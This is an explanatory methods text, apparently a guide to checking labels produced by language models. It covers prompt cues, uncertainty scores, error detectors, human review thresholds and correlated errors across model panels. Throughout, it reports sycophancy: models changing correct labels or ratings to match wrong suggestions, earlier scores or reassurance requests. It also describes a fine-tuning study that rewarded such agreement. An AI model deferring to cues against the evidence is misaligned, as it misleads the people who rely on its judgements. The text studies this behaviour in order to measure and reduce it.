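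The revision note explains part of the drop. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no note, 4.80 with the revision note, and 4.36 with the full template. The drop from 4.80 to 4.36 can't be attributed to the earlier score alone, because the template also added the attempt number and changed the layout. Separating these effects would require a template with an irrelevant number in place of the earlier score.

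Nobody told the models that the earlier score was random, and a low score from a competent judge is a reason to look for faults. This defence fits only some of their behaviour. In a separate test on a summary, GPT-4.1's rating rose by about 0.27 points for each point of the earlier score. But on the creative text it reacted almost identically to a 1.0 and a 3.9, whereas a judge who treated the score as evidence should react more strongly to the 1.0.

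Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested categorical labels, using 441 items from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had sorted the items into three classes. GPT-4.1 relabelled the 222 items that an older model had mislabelled.

| Added to the prompt | Wrong labels that GPT-4.1 corrected |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% |
| A revision note | 23.0% |
| The full template with the old wrong label | 11.3% |

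Here the revision note made almost no difference, while the full template halved the corrections. For the other 219 items, which the older model had labelled correctly, the researchers put a wrong label into the template. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 items it labelled correctly without the template, it switched 17 (10.2%) to the wrong label supplied. The researchers did no neutral rerun, but they had set the randomness to zero, and chance changes would not favour the supplied label so consistently.

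They then tried two remedies, step-by-step reasoning and a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

| GPT-4.1 with the full template | No remedy | Reasoning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rating of one summary | −0.43 | −0.63 | −0.46 |
| Correct labels that switched to the supplied wrong one | 10.2% | 13.4% | 4.3% |
| Change in labelling accuracy | −7.8 points | −5.5 points | 0 points |

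The warning worked for the campaign labels but not for the summary. Reasoning made the shift in ratings worse, and its effect on the labels was too uncertain to tell whether it helped. It did reduce deference in most of the models that Feng and colleagues tested. A remedy that works on one task therefore needs to be tested again on the next. Leaving out the earlier score avoids the problem without relying on the model to ignore that score.

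### Labels that name the source of a text

A prompt can also include information about a text's source. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open models two summaries of the same document and asked which was better. The same language model had written both summaries. Two people compared 100 such pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. The prompt labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by a traditional program. In further runs, the researchers swapped these labels or replaced them with placebo labels that carried no information about quality. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each model preferred summary 1.

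| Model | No labels | Summary 1 labelled as a language model's | Labels swapped | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Labels of any kind had a large effect on the choices, but the results don't show that the models favored one source over the other. If the models had favored a source, swapping the labels should have moved most choices to summary 2, yet every model still preferred summary 1. Placebo labels had a similar effect on four of the five models, so the presence of labels may have mattered more than their content. Without the swapped and placebo runs, the first two columns would have looked like clear evidence of a preference for language models.

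The study covers only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so its exact figures may not carry over to larger models, and it gives no margins of error. Its remedy is still useful. The model first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting each with quotations. It then had to base its scores and its choice on those notes, which it could not change. With or without labels, every model using this procedure called at least 81% of the pairs ties, and the rest split almost evenly.

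Listing the criteria without first fixing the evidence worked much less well. Gemma declared 840 ties when the summaries had no labels but only 215 when summary 1 carried the language-model label. An annotation job could fix the evidence by collecting quotations in one step and assigning the label from those quotations, unchanged, in the next. The model may still choose quotations that suit a cue, so it is better to keep the cue out of the first step as well.

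### Deference or plain sensitivity to the prompt

A label can change with the prompt even if the prompt doesn't suggest an answer. In Kotte (2026), *Two Wrongs, No Right*, three small open models labelled 280 tweets as against abortion, in favour of it or neither. Human labellers had marked 67.5% of the tweets as against. Kotte tried four prompts: a neutral one, one that described the model as a responsible assistant committed to safety and fairness, one that described it as a text-classification function, and one that asked for brief reasoning. The table shows the share of tweets that each model labelled "against".

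| Model | Neutral | Safety | Function | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.9% | 37.1% | 38.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.9% | 46.1% | 47.1% | 40.7% |
| Zephyr 7B | 27.9% | 25.0% | 28.2% | 29.6% |

Mistral's estimate of the share of tweets opposing abortion ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the prompt, a difference of 47 tweets. The choice of prompt could therefore have changed whether a researcher reported that a majority of the tweets opposed abortion.

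Most of the range looks like ordinary sensitivity to the prompt, although deference may account for some of Mistral's drop of 6.8 points under the safety prompt. That prompt might have acted as a cue because it told the model that it was being evaluated for alignment with human values, which could discourage it from attributing a strong position to anyone. Mistral used "against" less often under the safety prompt, but Qwen used it slightly more often. Mistral's estimate also fell almost as far when the prompt described the model as a mere function, which has no obvious social message. The largest change came from the request for reasoning, which doesn't favour any label.

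Each prompt had a single wording, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the safety message from the effect of its wording. A better test would use several wordings of the safety message and several neutral prompts. If all the safety versions moved the labels in one direction and the neutral prompts moved them in no consistent direction, the message would be the likely cause. An opposite cue that moved the labels back would strengthen the evidence.

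*SyPS* includes a check of this kind, in which nine open models judged statements that rested on unsupported assumptions, as well as forum posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. The researchers added a sentence to the neutral prompt, then repeated the test on a subset of items with two rewordings of that sentence. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models sided with the user, with the average for the rewordings in brackets.

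| Added sentence | Unsupported statements | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Request for reassurance | +22.4 (+19.8) | +15.3 (+14.2) |
| Expression of distress | −0.8 (+1.4) | +5.2 (+6.1) |
| Instruction to judge independently | −19.6 (−18.2) | −4.2 (−2.9) |

The request for reassurance had nearly the same effect however it was worded, so the models were evidently responding to its meaning. This is much better evidence of deference than the differences between Kotte's prompts.

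The last row is harder to interpret because the reference answer goes against the user in both sets of items. An instruction that made models more critical of everybody would therefore also look like an improvement. Anyone who plans to use such an instruction should also test it on items where the user is right.

Kotte's results also show why the test has to compare individual labels instead of totals. Zephyr labelled 43.0% of 500 tweets as hate speech, which matched the human total, but it missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 others. A cue could likewise change many labels in both directions and leave the total unchanged.

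### How the wording of a suggestion changes its effect

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) compared 21 ways of stating an opinion. They gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, presenting each question alone, with a correct opinion, and with an incorrect opinion. Every model did best with correct opinions and worst with incorrect ones.

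The wording with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it lowered average accuracy by 0.29, to 0.28. The next strongest wording attributed the wrong answer to an unnamed expert and lowered accuracy by 0.16. Part of the larger drop may come from the question itself, because the prompt has already stated what "we" think and a literal reader could answer "X" without believing it. When the same opinion was followed by "What do you think the answer is?", the drop was no larger than 0.16. Research teams often write instructions in the first person plural, so questions like "What do we call this event?" are worth rewriting as "Which codebook category applies?"

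Accuracy varied little, by at most 0.02, depending on whether the user claimed expertise, denied having it or claimed expertise in another field. An expert other than the user had more influence, which fits the strong effect of the Stanford professor in Feng and colleagues' experiment. Attributing the answer to ChatGPT had less effect than most other sources, so a draft label from another model may influence a model less than one from a human expert. Opinions that the user stated without confidence had the least effect.

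Larger models adopted wrong opinions less often, but they were not clearly better at correcting their own wrong answers while the user was suggesting a wrong one. Each question had one verifiable answer, which Seo and colleagues suggest may be why authority and social pressure mattered less than in earlier studies. Those cues could matter more for a label that needs interpretation, so a test should include more than one wording.

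### Whether knowledge protects against a cue

A model may follow a cue mainly when it has no other information. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B estimated quantities after the prompt mentioned a number. Some of the quantities were general knowledge, and others concerned commodities that Bose had invented. The anchoring index is 0 if the number has no effect and about 1 if the model gives that number as its estimate. People typically score around 0.49.

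The median index was exactly 0 for general knowledge in all six versions of the test but between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities, so knowledge seemed to eliminate the effect completely.

Relying on the number in the prompt may be rational rather than a bias because, as Bose points out, it was the only information available about an invented quantity. People who partly know an answer rely only partly on such a number. The model may not, but Bose has not yet tested it on questions for which it has partial information.

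The defence has limited force in labelling, because the text has to support the answer. If a text gives no information about the writer's job and the prompt includes an earlier coder's answer of "nurse", the right label is still "cannot determine".

A model can follow a cue even when it has the evidence. In the study of earlier scores, the models had the full text and the scoring rules, and most still changed their ratings. Claude Sonnet 5 changed some moral verdicts that it had given 21 times in a row. Bose's result gives some reason to expect weaker effects on clear items, but it comes from one model and simple numerical facts, so it doesn't justify leaving those items untested.

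### Keeping cues out of the prompt

The simplest protection is to blind the prompt by removing anything that hints at a wanted label. The evidence is strongest for removing earlier scores and labels, since the campaign items came from a real labelling task and the old labels halved the number of corrections. Someone should read a few complete prompts as the model receives them, in case the software has included such hints by accident. If the model has to review an earlier label, it can first assign its own without seeing the earlier one, then compare the two in a second call. The project keeps the independent label and can measure how often the review changes it.

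The case for hiding the study's hypothesis is less direct. Bose repeated an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. When the prompt described this as a group task, gpt-oss-120B never followed the others. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, it followed them 83.3% of the time, and in some of these replies it stated the correct answer before giving the group's wrong one. Naming the experiment had little effect on two Llama models. Naming a well-known experiment is a much stronger hint than stating an ordinary research hypothesis, but leaving the hypothesis out has no drawback.

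Researchers can still bias the results even when the model is blinded. Camuffo and colleagues warn that cheap labelling makes it easy to try many prompts until one produces the desired result. A team can prevent this by using a gold sample to settle on a prompt before it looks at any result that bears on the hypothesis.

A fresh session also helps when a coder disputes a label. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models accepted a conflicting answer more often when a user raised it in a follow-up message than when both answers appeared together for evaluation. The coder should therefore open a new session and present the two candidate labels side by side, without saying who proposed which. Swapping their order in a second run guards against a preference for the first option.

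The tests with requests for reassurance and the comparison of 21 phrasings give good support for neutral wording. Presenting a text as somebody else's also helps. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' verdicts on a post presented first as an unspecified person's and then as the user's own message. People who label their own essays or messages could use the same design.

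A label can still be wrong when the prompt is neutral. With Kotte's neutral prompt, Mistral underestimated opposition to abortion by 23.6 points, a larger error than any that the other prompts added. A paired test can't detect an error that appears in every run, so researchers also need to compare the labels with the gold labels.

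## What the model's own uncertainty reveals

Gold labels are expensive, so researchers usually have them for only a small part of their data. For the rest, they look for signs of a bad label in the model itself. They can repeat the question, read the probabilities the model computes as it writes, ask how confident it is, or train a detector on its internal workings. Each method scores every item, and researchers can then have a person check the items with the worst scores.

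### Asking the same question again

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, samples several answers to one question and checks whether the statements in the first answer recur in the others. A fact the model has learned well should recur, while an invented one should vary between answers. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in the same year and Farquhar and colleagues built on in 2024, groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

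With a fixed list of labels, the grouping step is unnecessary, because two answers have the same meaning only if they are the same label. Semantic entropy then reduces to the entropy of the label counts. If label *k* makes up a share $p_k$ of the samples, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Suppose ten runs on one news report give "protest" seven times, "disapprove" twice and "threaten" once. The entropy of these labels is 1.16 bits (0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332). An even split among three labels would give 1.58 bits. Ten identical labels would give 0, even if all ten were wrong.

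An entropy of 0 can also occur by chance. If a model gives its usual label 90% of the time, ten runs will all agree in about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰), and five runs in 59%. Entropy also ignores how far apart the ratings are, so five 1s and five 5s score the same as five 3s and five 4s. The standard deviation is a better measure for ratings.

The method works only if temperature, the setting that controls a model's randomness, is high enough for its labels to vary. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature while three models classified uses of the word "like" in British conversations. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite repeated its labels perfectly at temperatures of 0 and 0.5, yet it was less accurate than the other two models. At 1.5, every run of DeepSeek V4 Pro failed, largely because its output was no longer correctly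 formatted. The providers' default temperatures avoided both problems.

Repeated sampling needs no special access, but every sample requires a full model call. At the prices reported in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), one run over 3,000 tweets with GPT-5.4 costs about $4.11, so ten runs would cost about $41. With the older GPT-4o-mini, ten runs would cost about $2.40.

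### Errors that repeat

Having the model label the same text several times exposes guesses that change between runs. For a text about a night on a hospital ward, it may answer "nurse" in some runs and "doctor" in others. Repetition doesn't expose the model's reliance on memory instead of the text if it labels the famous choir singer "actor" every time.

A cue in every run can lower the measured uncertainty while making the label worse. Suppose ten runs of a neutral prompt give the correct label "protest" nine times and "disapprove" once, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. If adding a colleague's suggestion to the prompt produces "disapprove" all ten times, the entropy falls to 0.

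Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well several methods find such stable errors. They counted a wrong answer as stable if 15 further random samples all had the same meaning. The table gives the results for four open models on trivia and science questions as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that an error receives a higher uncertainty score than a non-error (*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, 2026). A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

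| Method | Unstable errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on internal activations, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Classifier on internal activations, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

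Semantic entropy fails on stable errors almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors that did not vary. The other methods' lower scores are more informative, because the selection did not guarantee them. Across nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer unstable errors, but as many stable ones or slightly more. If this holds for newer models, asking a model the same question repeatedly will catch a shrinking share of its errors.

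Annotation studies show the same limit. Reiter and colleagues had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, with three runs for each of 12 task designs. The designs differed in whether the model saw tweets singly or in batches, gave both labels together, and stated its confidence. Median agreement (kappa) was 0.91 between runs of the same design, 0.76 between designs, and 0.54 between the models and the majority of human annotators. People also disagree about offensive language, so model error doesn't explain all of the disagreement between models and annotators. Still, anyone who looked only at repeated runs would have thought the labels much more reliable than they were.

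Ten runs of one model are not equivalent to ten independent coders. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats repeated judgements by one model as correlated, and warns against using a model as a judge without checking it on labelled data. Changing the text or the cue, or using a different model, can reveal errors that repeating the prompt cannot.

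When the permitted values are known, a program can catch some of the invented answers that a model gives consistently. Tichý and colleagues asked models for the dictionary headword of Old English words. If the answer wasn't in the dictionary for that part of speech, the program substituted a spelling variant or asked the model again with a list of close candidates. It intervened in 3,418 of 36,998 cases, correcting 2,715 wrong answers and making 220 right ones wrong. It could not detect an answer that was a real headword but wrong in context.

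### Token probabilities

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. Where the provider returns these probabilities, they add almost nothing to the cost. *HyPAC* (2026), a method for dividing annotation between models and people, turns them into an uncertainty score by averaging over the *l* tokens of the answer:

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

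Here *x* is the input and $y_j$ is the token in position *j*. For a label that is a single token, *U* is 1 minus its probability. Longer labels can look too certain. Suppose the model writes "public protest" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99. The average is 0.77, so *U* is 0.23, but the probability of the whole label is 0.55 × 0.99, or 0.54. Short codes such as A, B and C avoid this problem.

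The confidence score should cover only the label, because brackets, field names and other fixed text have probabilities near 1 and would hide any doubt about it. A rationale written before the label can also inflate the score. Once the model has written that "the union shows public dissent", it may give the label "protest" a probability near 1, even if another run would have produced a different rationale and label.

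### Stated confidence

Researchers can ask any model for its confidence in a label, either in the labelling prompt or in a second prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* used a second prompt, which gave the model its earlier label and asked for the probability that the label was right.

Researchers can ask a model for its confidence in the labelling prompt or in a second prompt, but both methods have drawbacks. When Reiter and colleagues asked in the labelling prompt, the share of tweets labelled offensive rose by 2.3 percentage points and the share labelled hateful fell by 1.0. This also raised the cost by about 14% with GPT-5.4. A second prompt doesn't change the label, but it requires another call, and naming the label there could cue the model to approve it.

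A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that labels with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts *N* labels into groups by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b \rvert$$

For example, suppose 80 labels have 95% confidence and 80% accuracy, and 20 have 70% confidence and 65% accuracy. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.13.

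For choosing which labels to review, how well a model's confidence ranks wrong labels below correct ones matters more than calibration. A model that gives 80% for every item and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0, but its scores don't help a reviewer find the errors. Another model might give 99% for every correct label and 95% for every wrong one. It is badly overconfident, yet its scores separate the two groups perfectly.

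In the tweet study, stated confidence matched the model's own consistency better than it matched human judgement. Expected calibration error was between 0.05 and 0.10 when measured against another of the model's own labels, but 0.16 for offensive language and 0.11 for hate speech when measured against the human majority label. Confidence was still useful for finding labels that changed with the task design, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.93. GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 on both tasks.

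A model's confidence in a label is often higher when more people agree on that label. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for a probability for each category instead of a single label. One dataset had 3,575 news sentences, each of which five people had labelled as factual, as the writer's opinion or as mixed. When a model gave "factual" or "opinion" a higher probability, more of the five people had usually chosen that label. This pattern did not appear for "mixed", so a confidence threshold that works for one label may not work for another.

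The full set of probabilities is worth keeping even if the project needs only one label per item. Wang and Li combined model output with a few hundred human judgements to estimate statistical relationships. Using the probabilities gave more accurate estimates than using single labels in all nine pairings of model and dataset, but in only five without the human judgements.

Sometimes only the highest confidence rating is informative. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a model judge rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It agreed with people 92.8% of the time when it chose 5, but at about chance level when it chose 2 or 3. Keeping only the items rated 5 would make the dataset more reliable but overrepresent easy cases.

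These results may not hold for another model or task. Tichý and colleagues found that confidence was well calibrated in some runs but too high in others to identify the problem items. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes earlier work in which stated confidence was generally too high and no single prompting strategy fixed this across models and datasets. In the toxicity study by Casanova and colleagues, confidence stayed high even when the prompt contained the wrong definition.

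### Confidence under a cue

If training a model to agree with people also made it overconfident, its confidence would be a poor guide to which labels are sycophantic. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. Expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance. The training was short, and the model had often corrected the planted answers beforehand, so stronger training might have a larger effect.

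The experiment also doesn't show what happens when the prompt contains a cue, because none of the test questions had one. A project can find out by recording confidence in the paired runs described earlier. If the labels that change to match a wrong suggestion have high confidence, reviewing low-confidence items won't catch them.

Uncertainty measured without a cue is more promising. In *Who Flips?* by Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), correct answers that contained more hedging were more likely to change when the model later read an argument for a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 5 likewise yielded to cues most often on moral stories where its repeated answers had been divided. A project that can't remove every cue from its main prompt could therefore compute the uncertainty score from a separate, neutral prompt.

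### Detectors trained to recognise errors

As a model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text inside the network. Researchers can collect a model's answers, save the activations, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether an answer is correct. Running the probe adds almost no computation, but it requires an open model, and training it requires labelled examples, so researchers still need a gold sample.

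*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with semantic entropy on trivia questions. The probe had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844) but a lower one for Llama 3.2 3B (0.813 against 0.884). Many of Qwen's wrong answers had an entropy of zero, and the probe often rated them riskier than right answers with the same entropy. Combining the two scores usually worked better than entropy alone.

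Probes don't transfer easily to a new model, because different networks arrange their activations differently. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) instead used attention maps, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next. Their detector ignores the order of the network's parallel attention units, which differs between models. They trained it on five open models and tested it on a sixth, holding out each of the six in turn. The tasks were summarising, answering questions from passages and describing structured data, all of which, like labelling, give the model a source to follow. The detector's average AUROC was 0.694, compared with 0.598 for token probabilities and 0.514 for a transferred probe. Monitoring added 6 to 8% to the time Llama 2 13B took to write each token.

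Other detectors read only the finished text, so they also work with closed models. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained detectors that mark the individual tokens where a mathematical solution goes wrong. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the reference marks. On flawed solutions, the largest detector, with 8 billion parameters, scored 64 to 69 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged. In error-free solutions, it flagged 1 to 4% of tokens, and the smallest version flagged 5 to 11%.

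A similar detector might find unsupported words in a rationale, but it could flag many clean rationales even if false alarms on individual tokens are rare. If each token has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about 70% of clean 60-token rationales will contain at least one. Real false alarms probably cluster, which would lower this figure, so a project should measure the false-alarm rate per rationale.

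Thirteen teams entered the HalluScoring 2026 shared task, a public competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic question answering. The best AUROC was 0.772 on new questions and 0.767 on answers from models absent from the training data (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026, *Halluscoring 2026*). The winner on new questions had scored 0.941 on the development set, which teams used to tune their systems. Much of the drop may be because the test set contained only questions chosen because they provoke hallucinations. A simple baseline reached 0.764, so the more elaborate systems gained little. The rules limited detectors to 13 billion parameters and banned searching for evidence, so larger systems with search might do better.

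The competition's results don't include false-alarm rates but can be roughly converted into them. The table assumes that 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and that scores for right and wrong labels follow separate bell curves of equal width. The threshold catches 80 of the wrong labels.

| AUROC | Wrong labels caught | Correct labels flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 80 of 100 | about 500 of 900 |
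| 0.77 | 80 of 100 | about 380 of 900 |
| 0.90 | 80 of 100 | about 150 of 900 |

A reviewer using a detector that scores 0.77 would read about 460 items to find 80 errors. Reading 460 items at random would find about 46, so the detector helps, but far less than readers might expect from its score.

### When to send an item to a person

Some items should go to a person whatever their score, including those with a label outside the permitted list, a quotation that the program can't find in the text, or "cannot determine" on a field the analysis requires. For the rest, the project needs a threshold, which it can set using a gold sample. Phillips and colleagues choose the most lenient threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted items within a target.

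The table shows an invented gold sample of 400 items. The model labelled each item ten times with the final prompt and settings, and its most common label counts as its answer.

| Runs that agree | Items | Wrong | Error rate in this row | Error rate if the project accepts this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | 12 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 9 | 60 | 6 | 10% | 6.0% |
| 8 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 7.6% |
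| 7 | 30 | 9 | 30% | 9.5% |
| 6 or fewer | 30 | 15 | 50% | 12.5% |

With a target error rate of 6%, the project accepts items on which at least nine runs agree and sends the other 100 to a person. Those 100 contain 32 of the 50 errors, along with 68 correct labels. A target of 3% cannot be met, because 5% of the unanimous labels are wrong. Phillips and colleagues found the same problem in practice with one small model on biomedical questions. With entropy scores alone, no threshold brought the error rate below 15% unless the model declined nearly every question.

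The 6% error rate is an estimate based on 18 errors in 300 accepted items, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 9%. A project that must stay below 6% needs a stricter threshold or a larger gold sample. *HyPAC* builds a safety margin for this uncertainty into its choice of threshold. The project should then check the threshold on gold items that weren't used to set it.

A project can decide which items to review by comparing costs instead of setting a fixed target. Reviewing an item is worthwhile if its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of a wrong label, exceeds the cost of the review. If a wrong label costs as much as eight reviews, the project should review every row with an error rate above 12.5%, which here means items with eight or fewer matching runs. This assumes that the reviewer corrects every error. If the reviewer is less reliable, fewer items are worth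 reviewing.

The threshold applies only to the setup that produced it. In the tweet study, putting six tweets in each prompt lowered average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 percentage points, so a threshold set on single tweets would have sent too many batched tweets to review. Different labels may also need different thresholds, as the "mixed" category showed.

Routing can work well on suitable tasks. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier research on scoring short exam answers, in which sending low-confidence scores to human raters could eliminate serious errors on roughly half the test data. The reviewers should label the uncertain items instead of deleting them, since deleting them would leave mostly easy cases. They should also check a random sample of the accepted items, because 12 wrong labels in the example had the best possible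 score.

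## What a second model or a human reviewer catches

A different annotator may correctly label an item that one model gets wrong every time, an error that repeating the prompt wouldn't expose. If the codebook allows only one label per item and two annotators disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A project can have two models label everything and ask a person to settle the disagreements. This misses errors where both models give the same wrong label.

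Suppose two models each mislabel 200 of 1,000 posts in a yes-or-no task. The table compares the results when their errors are unrelated and when the models tend to mislabel the same posts.

| | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that both models mislabel | 40 | 102 |
| Posts on which the models disagree | 320 | 196 |
| Posts on which the models agree | 680 | 804 |
| Share of agreed labels that are right | 94% | 87% |

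The second pair agrees more often, but its agreed labels are less accurate. Agreement between two models is therefore poor evidence that the labels are accurate until the project team knows how often the models make the same errors.

A gold sample can show this. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) uses two measures. The first is the number of items both models mislabel divided by the number at least one mislabels, which is 0.11 for the first pair above and 0.34 for the second. The other is how often the two models chose the same wrong label when both were wrong. In a yes-or-no task this is always 100%, but with many categories it can be much lower, and disagreement then reveals more of the errors.

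### A majority vote among three models

With three models, a project can take the majority label without involving a person. Suppose each model is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability *p*³. There are three ways for exactly two to be right, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*). The majority is therefore right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

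For *p* = 0.80, the probability that the majority is right is 1.92 − 1.024 = 0.896, so voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. Voting only helps if the models are right more than half the time. At *p* = 0.40, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. With more than two categories, all three votes can differ, and the project needs a rule for such items.

Shared errors remove the gain. Suppose that on a share *s* of the items the three models behave like one model, all right with probability *p* or all wrong, and that their errors are independent on the rest. The majority's accuracy is then

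$$s\,p + (1-s)(3p^2 - 2p^3)$$

With *p* = 0.80, the accuracy of a three-model majority vote falls from 0.896 at *s* = 0 to 0.859 at *s* = 0.39, and to 0.80 at *s* = 1, where the second and third models add no accuracy. In this simple setup, *s* is also the correlation between any two models' errors.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) assumes instead that some items are harder than others for all the models. This gives a lower figure, about 0.826, for the same correlation of 0.39. In the paper's own data, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made trading calls on shares, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model, whereas independent errors would have made it right 64.9% of the time.

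### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. If that pattern continues, newer models will make fewer mistakes but share more of those they make.

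The closest evidence for labelling comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets, and 100 people had already labelled each item. In two of the datasets, annotators decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they choose the better of two explanations.

| Dataset | Majority of nine models | Best single model |
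|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent voters would provide as much information as *k* correlated ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

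Here $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. Nine models give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models at this correlation cannot raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Ten human labels on the same datasets were worth between four and six effective votes.

The nine models provided only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Many of the items in the full set may be ambiguous, so that a model that disagrees with most people isn't clearly wrong, but ambiguity can't fully explain the low number of effective votes.

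The usual ways of making a panel more diverse helped little. Two models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than two from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Rewording the prompt and raising the temperature made almost no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456. Giving accurate models more weight hardly improved the vote. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same datasets and still found only about two effective votes. They gained 0.1 to 1.1 points of accuracy in small panels by replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different mistakes.

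Models sometimes make the same error because one wrong option is attractive. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

Disagreement is still useful for choosing what a person should read. Kohli's nine models all gave the same label to 319 MNLI items, and 90.9% of those labels were right. On the other 681, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. A person who reviewed those 681 items would see about 251 of the majority vote's 280 errors, compared with about 191 in a random sample of the same size. But the person would have to read two thirds of the dataset, and 29 unanimous errors would remain.

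### Three models and a human reviewer

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined model agreement with human review in *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus*. Their models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) are several generations old, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the study separates the automatic labels from the reviewed ones, so readers can see what each part contributed.

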